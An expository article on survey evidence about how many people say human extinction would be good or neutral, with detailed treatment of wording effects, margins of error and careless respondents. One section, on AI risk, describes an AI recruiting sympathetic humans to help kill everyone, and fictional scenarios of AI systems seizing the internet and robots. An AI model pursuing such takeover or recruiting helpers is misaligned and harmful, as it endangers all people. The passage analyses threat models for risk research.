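# Survey evidence on how many people would welcome or accept human extinction

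## What it means to welcome or accept human extinction, and how a survey can ask

Human extinction means that no humans are alive and none will live again. Philosophers disagree about how bad it would be, and a few argue that it would not be bad at all. Research on what the general public thinks is newer. Earlier surveys had asked people whether and when they expected humanity to die out, but Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, reported that they knew of no study of how bad ordinary people thought extinction would be. The few later surveys broadly agree that most people say it would be bad, a sizeable minority say it would be neither good nor bad, and a small group say it would be good. That small group was about 7 per cent of the American respondents in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola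 and colleagues, 2026).

If 7 per cent of a sample say that human extinction would be good, that means only that 7 people in 100 picked "good" from a short list of answers to one wording of one question. Readers could easily mistake the figure for a count of people who want humanity gone, or even of people who would help to end it.

### Five things a respondent may mean

People welcome human extinction if they say it would be good, and accept it if they say it would be neither good nor bad, or that nobody needs to prevent it. Both are judgements about an outcome, and a loosely worded question easily mixes them up with a forecast, a wish or a plan.

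| What the respondent may mean | A question that asks for it |
|---|---|
| Expecting extinction | How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that humanity will die out in the next 100 years? |
| Not minding it | How strongly do you feel that people should prevent human extinction, from "not at all" to "very strongly"? |
| Thinking it good | Would human extinction be good, bad, or neither good nor bad? |
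| Wanting it soon | Would you prefer the last human being to die within your lifetime, in some later century, or never? |
| Being willing to help cause it | Would you give money or work to a group that was trying to kill every human being? |

Coleman and colleagues asked versions of the questions about how likely extinction is and whether it would be good or bad. Schubert and colleagues asked a version of the question about prevention. The questions about timing and help are illustrations.

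People can expect extinction and still mind it very much, although expecting it is easily confused with not caring. The median American whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent at 15 per cent, while most people in both countries called the prospect bad. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* overstates that gap in its title, because a voter may dread extinction and still rank the cost of living above it, since prices are something a government can act on this year. Coleman and colleagues' respondents similarly ranked reducing the risk of extinction, on average, below healthcare, poverty,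 education, homelessness, and law and order, though most of them thought extinction bad.

Not minding extinction is also different from thinking it good. A respondent may consider extinction neutral because nobody would be left to miss anything. Schubert and colleagues offered a choice between "bad" and "not bad", so a neutral respondent and one who welcomes extinction would give the same answer. A survey needs a third option to tell them apart.

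Whether a person calls extinction "good" can depend on when and how they imagine it happening. In 2024 Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction "in the next 100 years", which is closer to asking whether people want it than a question with no date would be. Even so, a person may judge that the Earth would be better off without humans and still hope that their own children live out their lives. Another may favour an end that comes over many generations, because people choose not to have children, and be horrified by any faster one. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone with a great deal of suffering, but some did not, and someone who imagines a slow decline in births means something very different by "good". A questionnaire for philosophers, Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, has separate questions on whether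 extinction would be good, bad or neutral, whether causing or allowing it would be wrong, and whether the answer changes if the extinction is wholly voluntary or a new human species takes over.

The gap between wishing for extinction and acting to cause it is larger still. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined an asteroid that is about to wipe out all life, and a button that would deflect it. According to *Anti-life Ethics*, a hostile reply from the Mises Institute, Crisp was unsure whether one should press the button, given how much suffering there is in the world. Being unsure whether to stop an asteroid is very different from being willing to send one. A 2024 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*, asked about a button that would end humanity instead. The running count was two yes and three no, which isn't evidence of how common either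 view is. But one participant who saw no harm in extinction still voted no, saying that pressing the button wouldn't be wrong because nobody experiences not existing.

### Why anyone would say that extinction is good

The best-known reason for welcoming human extinction is the harm humans do to nature. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which dates from 1991, holds that humans should stop having children so that nature can recover. It doesn't call for violence, so a supporter could answer "good" to the survey question about extinction and "no" to every question about killing.

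Others start from the suffering in human life. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and that adding happiness counts for little or nothing. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) cites a 1958 paper by the philosopher R. N. Smart, who pointed out that the view seems to call for destroying humanity, since that would end human suffering. Smart meant this as an objection. Many people who give priority to suffering reject the conclusion, but some accept it.

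A person may also think that humanity deserves to die out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains fictional scenarios in which AI plays a part in killing all or nearly all people. One of the characters' motives is justice for past genocides, oppression and environmental damage.

Religious hope for the end of the world is different, because the believer usually looks forward to what comes next. Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told the broadcaster DW that people can better tolerate distressing global threats if they expect a utopia afterwards and think that their own actions matter (interview reprinted by LatestLY as *American apocalypse*, 2026). A few believers have tried to make the end come sooner. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes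 an American militia leader named Ellison who believed that an apocalyptic race war would hasten the Second Coming. But Coleman and colleagues note that many religious traditions describe a catastrophe that humanity survives. A believer who longs for the end of the world may therefore not want human extinction, but a survey that asks about "the end of the world" will still count that person as welcoming it.

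The newest of the common reasons is that something better might replace humanity. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* contrasts philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no creatures like us in the future, with people who would be glad to see intelligent machines succeed us. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* presents Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in computer science, as a distinguished advocate of machine succession. Sutton compared creating AI to having children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a misbehaving child off. On its own, that comparison is an argument against controlling AI, which is a weaker position than calling human extinction good.

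These reasons can conflict. An environmentalist who wants the forests back has no reason to welcome machines that might cover the land with solar panels. People with the same motive can also have different goals. The book chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four goals that destructive people may have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. The first three can leave survivors. Someone who despises modern society may tick "good" on a question about extinction while thinking of that society's collapse. This is one reason Coleman and colleagues stated in their 2024 question that no human being would ever live again.

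### How to read a survey figure

A survey's results depend heavily on who answered it. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Fox News (2026) used random selection for an April poll of 1,001 registered voters. Most research on extinction uses cheaper opt-in samples of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for pay. For example, Coleman and colleagues recruited Americans through the opt-in platform Prolific and Chinese participants through another, Lucid.

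Pollsters can bring an opt-in sample closer to the population by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. YouGov's *What Americans think about overpopulation, birth rates, and children* (2026), for example, uses answers from 1,106 members of an opt-in panel, weighted by age, race, education, past vote and other traits. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measured. If people who fill in surveys for money are gloomier than others of the same age, education and politics, the weighted result will still overstate how gloomy the population is.

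Sampling error is the difference between sample and population that comes from the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Coleman and colleagues' 2024 survey had 251 respondents. If 7 per cent of a sample that size, about 17 people, give a particular answer, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a true share anywhere from roughly 4 to 10 per cent would fit the result. With 1,000 respondents, the margin falls to about 1.6 points.

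Weighting widens the margin of error further. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute, has a stated margin of 4.2 points, while the formula gives 3.1 for an evenly split question. Heavy weighting is probably the reason, since it makes a sample about as imprecise as a smaller unweighted one. For opt-in samples, the formula gives at best a lower bound on the uncertainty, because respondents weren't chosen at random.

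An attention check is a question with a known right answer, used to find respondents who aren't reading. Coleman and colleagues removed 13 of 198 American recruits (7%) and 59 of 202 Chinese recruits (29%) for failing one. AIPI instead used attention checks in its weighting. Neither method detects respondents who read carefully but answer as a joke.

Researchers can test how a change in a survey affects the answers by randomly assigning respondents to different versions and comparing the results. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. A randomly chosen half first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million people. The median answer about extinction was 20 per cent without the city question and 9.5 per cent with it. Because the groups were chosen at random, the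 researchers could attribute the difference to the city question.

Such gaps are hard to interpret when respondents are not randomly assigned to a question. *My hobby running deranged surveys* reports a hobbyist's finding that 6 per cent of Americans in a paid online poll thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, while 12 per cent thought the same of AI that improves itself. The difference in wording may have doubled the share, or the two groups of respondents may have already differed. Either way, a single-digit percentage can double between two questions that an expert would regard as nearly the same.

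Pre-registration means publishing the questions, the sample size and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It stops researchers from trying several exclusion rules or wordings and reporting whichever gives the most striking number. Schubert and colleagues pre-registered their two large experiments, and Coleman and colleagues pre-registered their 2024 survey and the experiment with the city. Pre-registration matters more than usual for an answer as rare as "good", because keeping or dropping a handful of respondents can move the figure by a percentage point or two.

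### Why the number matters for AI risk

An AI that planned to kill everyone might at some stage need people to run a laboratory, move money or open the door of a data centre. It could deceive, pay or threaten them, but some people might help it knowingly because they sympathise with human extinction. The more such people there are, the harder the AI could be to stop.

The worry predates the current concern with AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses technologies that could let small groups do enormous damage. He coined the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Critch and Tsimerman apply the idea to AI in their stories. In one, small groups who want everyone dead use AI systems to rehearse the killing in simulated worlds until the plan works. In another, two AI systems seize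 the internet and many of the world's robots, and "more than a few percent, but still less than half" of humanity takes their side in the resulting war.

The stories are fictional and contain no data on how many people would do such things. In the second story, the humans who join the AI systems want to be on the winning side, and an employee leaks crucial code for cash and out of fear. None of them needs to think human extinction would be good, so a survey about extinction would miss them.

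Survey figures are the nearest thing to a count of the people who do share the aim, but they are easy to misuse. Seven per cent of the world's adults would be about 400 million people. Using that number as a count of potential helpers means extrapolating from small American opt-in samples to the whole world, and assuming that anyone who says an outcome would be good is offering to help bring it about. The true number depends on how many of the 7 per cent hold the view they ticked, and on how few of those would ever act on it.

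## Asking directly whether human extinction would be good or bad

Researchers have asked the public directly in two published studies whether human extinction would be good or bad. Schubert and colleagues offered two answers. Coleman and colleagues offered three, and the figure of about 7 per cent comes from their study. The two teams were not wholly independent, since the psychologist Lucius Caviola belonged to both.

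### Two answers: bad or not bad

In their first study, Schubert and colleagues recruited 210 Americans and kept the 183 who finished the survey and passed an attention check. Of these, 143 (78 per cent) said that human extinction would be bad, with a margin of error of about 6 points by the usual formula for a random sample. The other 40 chose "not bad", and some of them probably had no opinion.

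The participants also rated extinction on a seven-point scale from 1 ("definitely not bad") to 7 ("definitely bad"). The average was 5.61 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 2.11. At least a few participants must have chosen 1 or 2, meaning they were fairly sure that extinction would not be bad, because if everyone had answered 3 or higher, the standard deviation could have been at most 1.9 with that average.

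When asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, participants gave an average answer of 6.01 on a scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". The two scales have different labels, so the gap between 5.61 and 6.01 may mean little.

People who expected a good future tended to judge extinction more harshly. Schubert and colleagues asked how good the world would become if humanity did not go extinct, and the average answer was 4.48, where 4 meant about as good as the present. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between this answer and the seven-point rating of extinction was 0.51. This means that a straight-line relation between the two accounts for about a quarter of the variation in either one (0.51² = 0.26). The rating of extinction was less strongly correlated with general optimism (0.32) and with the belief that the world gets better when a happy person comes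 into existence (0.22).

This pattern makes sense if people think of extinction partly as the loss of a future, because losing a miserable future is less bad. Some of those who answer "not bad" may have nothing against humanity but expect things to go badly for it. But a correlation can't show which belief came first. A gloomy temperament could lower both ratings, and the link with general optimism makes that quite plausible. Either way, researchers who ran the survey during a war or a pandemic might find more people accepting extinction than they would have a year earlier.

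### Three answers: good, bad or neither

Coleman and colleagues put their question to Americans in July 2022, to people in China in February 2023, and to a new sample of Americans in March 2024. Professional translators translated the materials into Mandarin for the Chinese sample, and a native speaker reviewed the translation.

The 2024 question was "Would it be good or bad if humanity went extinct ..." Respondents could answer "good", "neither good nor bad" or "bad". The question came before those about how likely extinction is and how it ranks against other problems, so those could not have influenced the answers. In their article, Coleman and colleagues quote the full wording only for this survey. They say that in the two earlier surveys they asked whether human extinction would be good, bad or neither, and they report all three sets of answers as answers about extinction in the next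 100 years.

| Survey | Respondents | Bad | Neither | Good | Number of people who said "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% | 12 |
| China, February 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% | 13 |
| United States, March 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% | 17 |

The last column is each share multiplied by the number of respondents. In all, 42 people said that human extinction would be good, and the range of 7 to 9 per cent is based on their answers. More than three times as many, 144 people, said it would be neither good nor bad.

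Right after the three-way question in 2024, the same 251 people rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). The average was 5.56, almost the same as the 5.61 in Schubert and colleagues' earlier study, but this is partly a coincidence because the scales measure different things. Schubert and colleagues' scale runs from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad", so a person who is certain that extinction would be slightly bad should answer 7, but might answer 2 or 3 on Coleman and colleagues' scale.

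The two sets of answers from 2024 are slightly inconsistent. Only 166 people had said "bad", but 185 (73.7 per cent) then rated extinction 5 or higher for badness, above the midpoint of the scale. At least 19 of the 85 people who had answered "good" or "neither" must have been among them. A few may have misread one of the questions. Others may have ticked "neither good nor bad" because they thought extinction would be terrible for people and good for wildlife, and then answered the second question thinking only of the harm to people. The second question also presupposes some badness to rate and has no number for "good", so people who welcomed extinction had to share the bottom of the scale with people who found it neutral.

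### What respondents had in mind

To find out why people answered as they did, Coleman and colleagues also asked the American participants in the 2022 survey to rate reasons why extinction might be good or bad, from 1 (the weakest) to 7 (the strongest). The highest-rated reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die.

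The first two reasons would apply even if nobody suffered. But participants were rating reasons the researchers had written, and people can agree with a good reason they would never have thought of themselves. The article names no leading reasons for calling extinction good. Only 12 participants gave that answer, so their ratings alone would have been too unstable to rank.

In 2024 Coleman and colleagues asked what sort of extinction people had imagined. About half had assumed a sudden end and half a gradual one. Participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered the painless one bad, so most people seem to object to more than the suffering.

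However, an average can hide a minority who disagree. Some people who said "bad" might say "neither", or even "good", about an end that hurt nobody. The published shares are all for extinction in general, so they don't show how many people would do this. The share who would welcome some form of extinction could therefore be well above 7 per cent. Some of the 42 people who said "good" may have been picturing a peaceful end, so the share who would welcome a violent one could be well below 7 per cent.

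### How precise the 7 per cent is

The two American surveys gave almost identical shares, 6.5 and 6.8 per cent. The close match is partly luck and makes the figure look more reliable than it is. Two random samples of 185 and 251 people from the same population would typically differ by about 2 points on an answer this rare.

Together, the American surveys give 29 people out of 436, or 6.65 per cent. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 4.3 to 9.0 per cent. That formula is slightly inaccurate for rare answers because it calculates the sampling error as if the true share equalled the sample share. Results would vary more from sample to sample if the true share were 9 per cent than if it were 4 per cent, so the interval should extend further above 6.65 per cent than below it.

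The Wilson interval allows for this. It contains every possible true share for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it works out the standard error separately for each of those possible shares. The formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share in the sample (0.0665), n is the number of respondents (436) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The first two terms add up to 0.0709, the part after the ± sign comes to 0.0238, and the divisor is 1.0088. The two ends of the interval are then

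(0.0709 − 0.0238) ÷ 1.0088 = 0.047

(0.0709 + 0.0238) ÷ 1.0088 = 0.094

or 4.7 and 9.4 per cent. The upper end is twice the lower one, so anyone who multiplies the 7 per cent by a population carries that twofold uncertainty along.

For the Chinese survey (13 people out of 143), the same formula gives an interval of 5.4 to 14.9 per cent. The Chinese share is 2.4 points above the combined American one, but the margin of error on that difference is more than 5 points. The surveys therefore give no real evidence that people in China are more likely to welcome extinction than Americans are. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two countries' respondents came from different platforms and answered in different languages.

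As with any opt-in sample, these intervals understate the uncertainty. The Americans in the two surveys were 39 and 36 years old on average, well below the average for American adults. Combining the samples also assumes that respondents understood the 2022 and 2024 questions in the same way. The calculation further assumes that all 29 people meant what they ticked, but two or three careless answers in every hundred would account for a large part of a 7 per cent share.

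### How the wording changes the answer

Comparing the two studies gives the clearest sign that wording matters. When offered two answers, 78 per cent of Americans chose "bad", compared with 67 per cent of the combined American samples when offered three. This 11-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 7 points. The most likely explanation is that some people with no strong view lean towards "bad" when they have to choose, but take a middle answer if there is one. This is only a reasonable guess, because respondents were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and the studies also differed in date and in the rest of the wording.

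Neither study shows how many people would say "good" if the only alternative were "bad". The 114 Americans who answered "neither" in Coleman and colleagues' survey would then have had to choose one of the two. If one in five of them had chosen "good", the share giving that answer would have risen from just under 7 per cent to almost 12, with no change in anyone's opinion.

People who did not know also had to choose "neither good nor bad", as no other answer fit. In YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022), a poll of 1,747 British adults, 27 per cent answered "don't know" when asked how long humans would take to die out. Whether extinction would be bad is an easier question, so the same percentage cannot be assumed for it. Still, some of the quarter of Americans who seem to accept extinction may never have thought about it. Offering "don't know" as a fourth answer would separate them from people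 who have considered the matter and find it neutral.

The phrase "in the next 100 years" probably lowers the number of people who say "good". Extinction within a century would mean that most respondents' children or grandchildren died early or had no descendants. Without a date, a respondent could be thinking of extinction millions of years away, which is much easier to view calmly. The verb may matter too, since "wiped out" suggests violence and "go extinct" does not. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared those two phrases, but in a question about how likely the event was. No published experiment seems to vary the date or the verb in a question about whether extinction would be good.

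A survey written for philosophers had a subtler problem in its wording. The philosopher Émile Torres announced the survey on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, as anonymous, about 50 questions long, and open to professors and students. One item asked whether people agreed that "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good." A reader pointed out that this has two meanings. Taken literally, it means that such a world would be better than nothing at all, but most people would take it to mean that the world would be better without humans than with them.

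The two readings can lead the same person to opposite answers. Someone who loves both people and whales could agree with the literal statement because they think a world with only whales would be good, but still think a world with both would be much better. Someone who believes that wild animals mostly suffer could think the Earth would be better off without humans, but still not good. Coleman and colleagues' question avoids most of this problem because it asks whether it would be good "if humanity went extinct", which is a change from the present. But respondents then have to judge the deaths as well as the world without humans that follows.

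Another item in the philosophers' survey attributed extinction to "a series of bad decisions and incompetent actions". One reader noted that people who would be glad of extinction might reject that description because they thought the decisions wise, whatever they believed about the causes. Disagreement with the item is therefore hard to interpret. Another respondent chose "neither agree nor disagree" for many of the questions, perhaps most, because they called for predictions that nobody can make, and wrote that the honest answer was "I simply don't know". If a philosopher uses the middle option this way, members of the public very likely do too.

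Torres replied that many philosophers had reviewed the questions beforehand without complaint, and promised to try to resolve the ambiguity. A better safeguard is cognitive interviewing, in which a few ordinary respondents explain aloud what they take a question to mean. No results from the philosophers' survey appear to have been published. Any results would describe only the people who followed a link on a website and chose to take part, who may have had stronger views on extinction than other philosophers.

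In the same discussion, Torres explained that most of the questions were about "terminal extinction", in which the human population permanently falls to zero and leaves no successors. Others were about our species becoming a new, posthuman one. Coleman and colleagues' wording rules out any later human being but does not mention successors, so a respondent who imagines intelligent machines or altered descendants carrying on may answer "good" without favouring terminal extinction. Torres also observed that nearly all world religions are incompatible with terminal extinction, because they teach that souls are immortal or that humans have a part in a cosmic plan. Many believers who answer the question are therefore judging something they think is impossible.

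### No national survey has asked the question

No nationally representative survey in any country appears to have asked whether human extinction would be good or bad. Pollsters have asked closely related questions several times. In a British poll, YouGov asked when humans would die out, how likely an extinction event was in the respondent's lifetime (9 per cent said likely), what might cause it, and which threats the government should plan for, but not whether extinction would matter.

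The omission is more striking in YouGov's *Extinction* (2022), a survey of 1,000 American adult citizens. YouGov asked whether people supported scientists' efforts to stop animal species from going extinct, and 74 per cent did while 11 per cent opposed them. Its only question about humans was how long the species would last. Seven per cent said less than 100 years, 21 per cent said humans would never die out, and 31 per cent were not sure. Jain's 2026 poll of American voters likewise covered how likely extinction from AI is and how AI ranks as an issue, but not whether extinction would be good or bad.

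YouGov's *Do you think the U.S. would be better off or worse off* (2026) comes closer to measuring a value judgement. In January 2026, 2,687 American adults said whether the country would be better or worse off with 100 million fewer people. It would be a mistake to count those who answered "better off" as welcoming extinction, because a person can give that answer while thinking of house prices, traffic or immigration, and a smaller population does not require anyone to die early.

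A project at the Oregon Research Institute in the United States may fill the gap. According to the institute's *The End of the World*, the project began in May 2025 with National Science Foundation funding and runs until the end of April 2028. The researchers plan nationally representative surveys, experiments, focus groups and cognitive interviews. They are doing this partly because some people may be indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. They plan to study how people perceive the risks, how much action they think is needed and which policies they prefer, but do not specify whether they will ask if extinction would be good or bad. The institute has not posted any results.

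A good national survey would have to be much larger than the existing ones. With a random sample of 2,000 people and a true share of 7 per cent who say "good", the margin of error would be about 1.1 points. Testing the effect of the wording would require a larger sample. If removing "in the next 100 years" raised the share from 7 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 1,350 people for each version of the question, or 2,700 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance. That is more than six times the 436 Americans behind the present figure.

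## Checking whether people mean the answer they give

A larger survey would reduce sampling error but would still include people who tick answers they don't believe. Some respondents click without reading, some misread the question, and some find it funny to say that humanity should die out. If such people make up 5 per cent of a sample of 400, they will probably make up about 5 per cent of a sample of 40,000 from the same source.

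Wrong answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Suppose that 10 people in a sample of 1,000 hold some unusual view, and that 2 per cent of the other 990 claim to hold it through carelessness or as a joke. The survey will then record about 20 false positives along with the 10 real believers. Only 10 people could wrongly deny the view, so errors in that direction can't offset the false positives. On a question that splits people evenly, careless answers largely cancel out. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew's work on methods, says that opt-in polls can come close to probability polls on whether adults approve of the president, but have given wrong figures for rarer things, such as belief in conspiracy theories and support for political violence.

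### A model of careless answers

Suppose that a share c of respondents choose at random among "good", "bad" and "neither good nor bad", so that a third of them say "good". Everyone else answers sincerely, and a share p of these careful respondents say "good". The share of the whole sample that says "good" is then

c/3 + (1 − c)p.

Anyone who has the observed share and a guess at c can work out p:

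p = (observed share − c/3) ÷ (1 − c).

The observed share in the two American surveys by Coleman and colleagues was 6.65 per cent. If 12 per cent of the respondents were careless, then c/3 is 4 per cent, and p is (0.0665 − 0.04) ÷ 0.88 = 0.030, or 3 per cent.

| Careless share (c) | Careless people among 436 | Their "good" answers | Everyone else's "good" answers | True share among everyone else (p) |
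|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 29 | 6.65% |
| 9% | 39 | 13 | 16 | 4% |
| 12% | 52 | 17 | 12 | 3% |
| 20% | 87 | 29 | 0 | 0% |

If one respondent in five was clicking at random, the surveys contain no evidence that anyone welcomes extinction. Careless answers affect the majority result much less. If 12 per cent of respondents were careless, the share of careful respondents who say "bad" would be 72 per cent, compared with the 67 per cent observed among all respondents.

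The model assumes that careless people choose each of the three answers equally often, and that careful people understand the question and answer it truthfully. People who answer as a joke violate the first assumption, because they will nearly always choose "good". One joker therefore adds about as many false positives as three people who click at random.

Treating p as the share in the whole population also assumes that careless people would give the same mix of answers as everyone else if they paid attention, which may not be true. If 12 per cent of the sample is careless, sincere "good" answers make up 2.7 per cent of the sample. If up to a fifth of the careless people also welcome extinction, the share for the whole sample is between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent.

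### How careless people answer

*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of the problem, suggests that careless respondents don't choose answers at random. The researchers compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything. These respondents made up 4 to 7 per cent of the four opt-in samples, but only 1 per cent of the two panels that recruit from randomly chosen home addresses.

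The bogus respondents favoured positive answers. Of these, 78 per cent approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84 per cent approved of the health care law Obamacare. Some wrote "Great product" in answer to political questions. Kennedy and colleagues think these people treat every survey as market research and try to please whoever is paying.

Careless people may choose "good" more than a third of the time because it is the positive answer of the three offered in the question about extinction. Its position may also matter, since inattentive people tend to pick answers near the top of a list. Coleman and colleagues name "good" first when they describe the answers. If it also came first on the screen, inattentive people would have chosen it more often.

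However, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, found that inattentive respondents most often chose the midpoint of a five-point scale. If inattentive respondents also prefer the midpoint when asked about extinction, "neither good nor bad", they inflate the share who seem to accept extinction more than the share who seem to welcome it.

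The next table shows how much this matters. Each entry is the value of p that would produce the observed 6.65 per cent.

| Careless share (c) | If a fifth of careless people say "good" | If a third do | If half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 9% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 12% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 0% | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because the careless people alone would produce more "good" answers than the surveys recorded.

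### What attention checks miss

In their first two surveys, Coleman and colleagues removed the 13 Americans and 59 Chinese recruits who failed the attention check. In 2024 they removed only the 7 of 258 recruits who didn't finish, so anyone who clicked through to the end without reading stayed in the sample. Of the 29 "good" answers from Americans, 17 came from that survey.

If the 13 Americans had stayed in the 2022 sample and answered at random, the share saying "good" would have been about 8 per cent instead of 6.5. In the 2024 survey, which had no such filter, 6.8 per cent said "good". This might mean that the filter made little difference, but the gap is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

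A typical attention check catches few bogus respondents. Kennedy and colleagues told respondents to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention, and 84 per cent of the bogus ones did. People who fake answers for money have a good reason to read a question that could cost them their payment. A check for answering too fast also failed to catch most of them, with 87 per cent passing.

If careless people answer at random, the check in the 2022 survey must have caught more than 16 per cent of them. One in three random clickers would choose "good", so the 12 "good" answers in that survey could have come from at most about 36 of them. The check caught 13 people, so it caught at least 13 out of 49 careless people, or about a quarter. If it had caught only 16 per cent, about 68 careless people would have stayed in the sample and given about 23 "good" answers.

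The Chinese figure depends even more on how well the check worked, because so many people failed it. If the check caught four in five careless respondents, about 15 remained among the 143, and p is about 6 per cent instead of the reported 9.1. If it caught two in three, about 30 remained, and p falls to just under 3 per cent.

Questions with an impossible answer catch more. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four of them to 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources:

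- 6 per cent said that they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist.
- 8 per cent said that they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, a type of which only two were ever built.
- 9 per cent said that they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920.
- 10 per cent said that they had visited the International Space Station.

In all, 18 per cent said yes to at least one. Removing these respondents also reduced another suspicious pattern, saying yes to 10 or more of 15 unrelated questions, from 7 per cent of respondents to 1 per cent.

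With c at 18 per cent, the model would give a p below 1 per cent. But the figure doesn't apply directly to the American surveys of extinction, whose respondents came from Prolific and may have been more careful. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found that companies with their own panels supplied better answers than marketplaces that pass on other companies' respondents. Prolific has its own panel, but it also paid for the study and employs the lead author, Andrew Gordon, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

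### False answers can also distort who seems to hold a view

In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center put the same statement to 5,140 members of a panel recruited at random by post (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Only 3 per cent of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group.

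People who fake their answers often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In an earlier opt-in survey, Pew Research Center asked whether respondents held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of those under 30 said yes, as did 24 per cent of those who described themselves as Hispanic and 2 per cent of everyone else. If an opt-in survey found that young people were especially likely to welcome extinction, the first thing to check would be how many of them had also made claims as implausible as holding a submarine licence.

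Westwood and colleagues show with an example how inattentive answers can exaggerate a link. Suppose that among attentive people, 15 per cent of those with some trait support violence, against 5 per cent of those without it. Suppose also that a fifth of the sample is inattentive, and that 80 per cent of these people claim the trait and 80 per cent say they support violence. The measured gap then rises from 10 points to almost 22. Careless answers can therefore create a link as well as blur one. A finding that lonely or angry people are more likely to welcome extinction could arise in the same way.

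### The "Lizardman's constant"

The best-known rule of thumb for such errors comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* (2013). In a telephone poll, 4 per cent of Americans had said they believed that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Alexander thought it plausible that all of them had pressed the wrong button, gone along with what the pollster seemed to think, or answered out of annoyance or mischief. He suggested that pollsters add a question such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtract the share who say yes from their other results.

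Subtracting 4 percentage points from 6.65 per cent leaves 2.65 per cent, close to the 3 per cent that the model gives when c is 12 per cent. The results are close because 12 per cent of people choosing at random among three answers also produce 4 per cent false positives.

The rule is a good reason to distrust a small percentage, but a poor way to correct one, because the error rate varies. Within one sample, Mercer found rates from 6 to 10 per cent on impossible items, and the rate for the submarine question was twelve times as high among self-described Hispanics as among others. Each answer also attracts more random clicks when a question has two options than when it has five.

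Alexander also pointed out that people sometimes give strange answers deliberately without quite meaning them. In the same poll 13 per cent said that Obama was the Antichrist, and many of them were probably just expressing dislike of him. Someone who has just read the news may, in the same spirit, say that extinction would be good. Neither an attention check nor an impossible item would catch that person.

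### Support for political violence

Research on political violence shows that a figure can fall a long way when the questions improve. Earlier surveys asked Americans how much they felt it was justified for their own party to use violence, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted every answer except "not at all" as support, so a person clicking at random would count as a supporter four times out of five, compared with one time in three in the extinction model. As Westwood and colleagues point out, if 31 per cent of respondents clicked at random and nobody supported violence, measured support would still be 24.8 per cent.

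The study consisted of four experiments with 4,904 people. In three of them, respondents read a short news story about a specific attack and then had to say which state it happened in. The table shows how many called a politically motivated attack justified.

| Attack in the story | Could not name the state | "Justified", among those who could not | "Justified", among those who could |
|---|---|---|---|
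| Driving a car at political opponents | 31% | 37.9% | 12.1% |
| Murder | 19% | 33.8% | 4.4% |
| Murder (repeated with YouGov's panel) | 19% | 28.3% | 5.9% |

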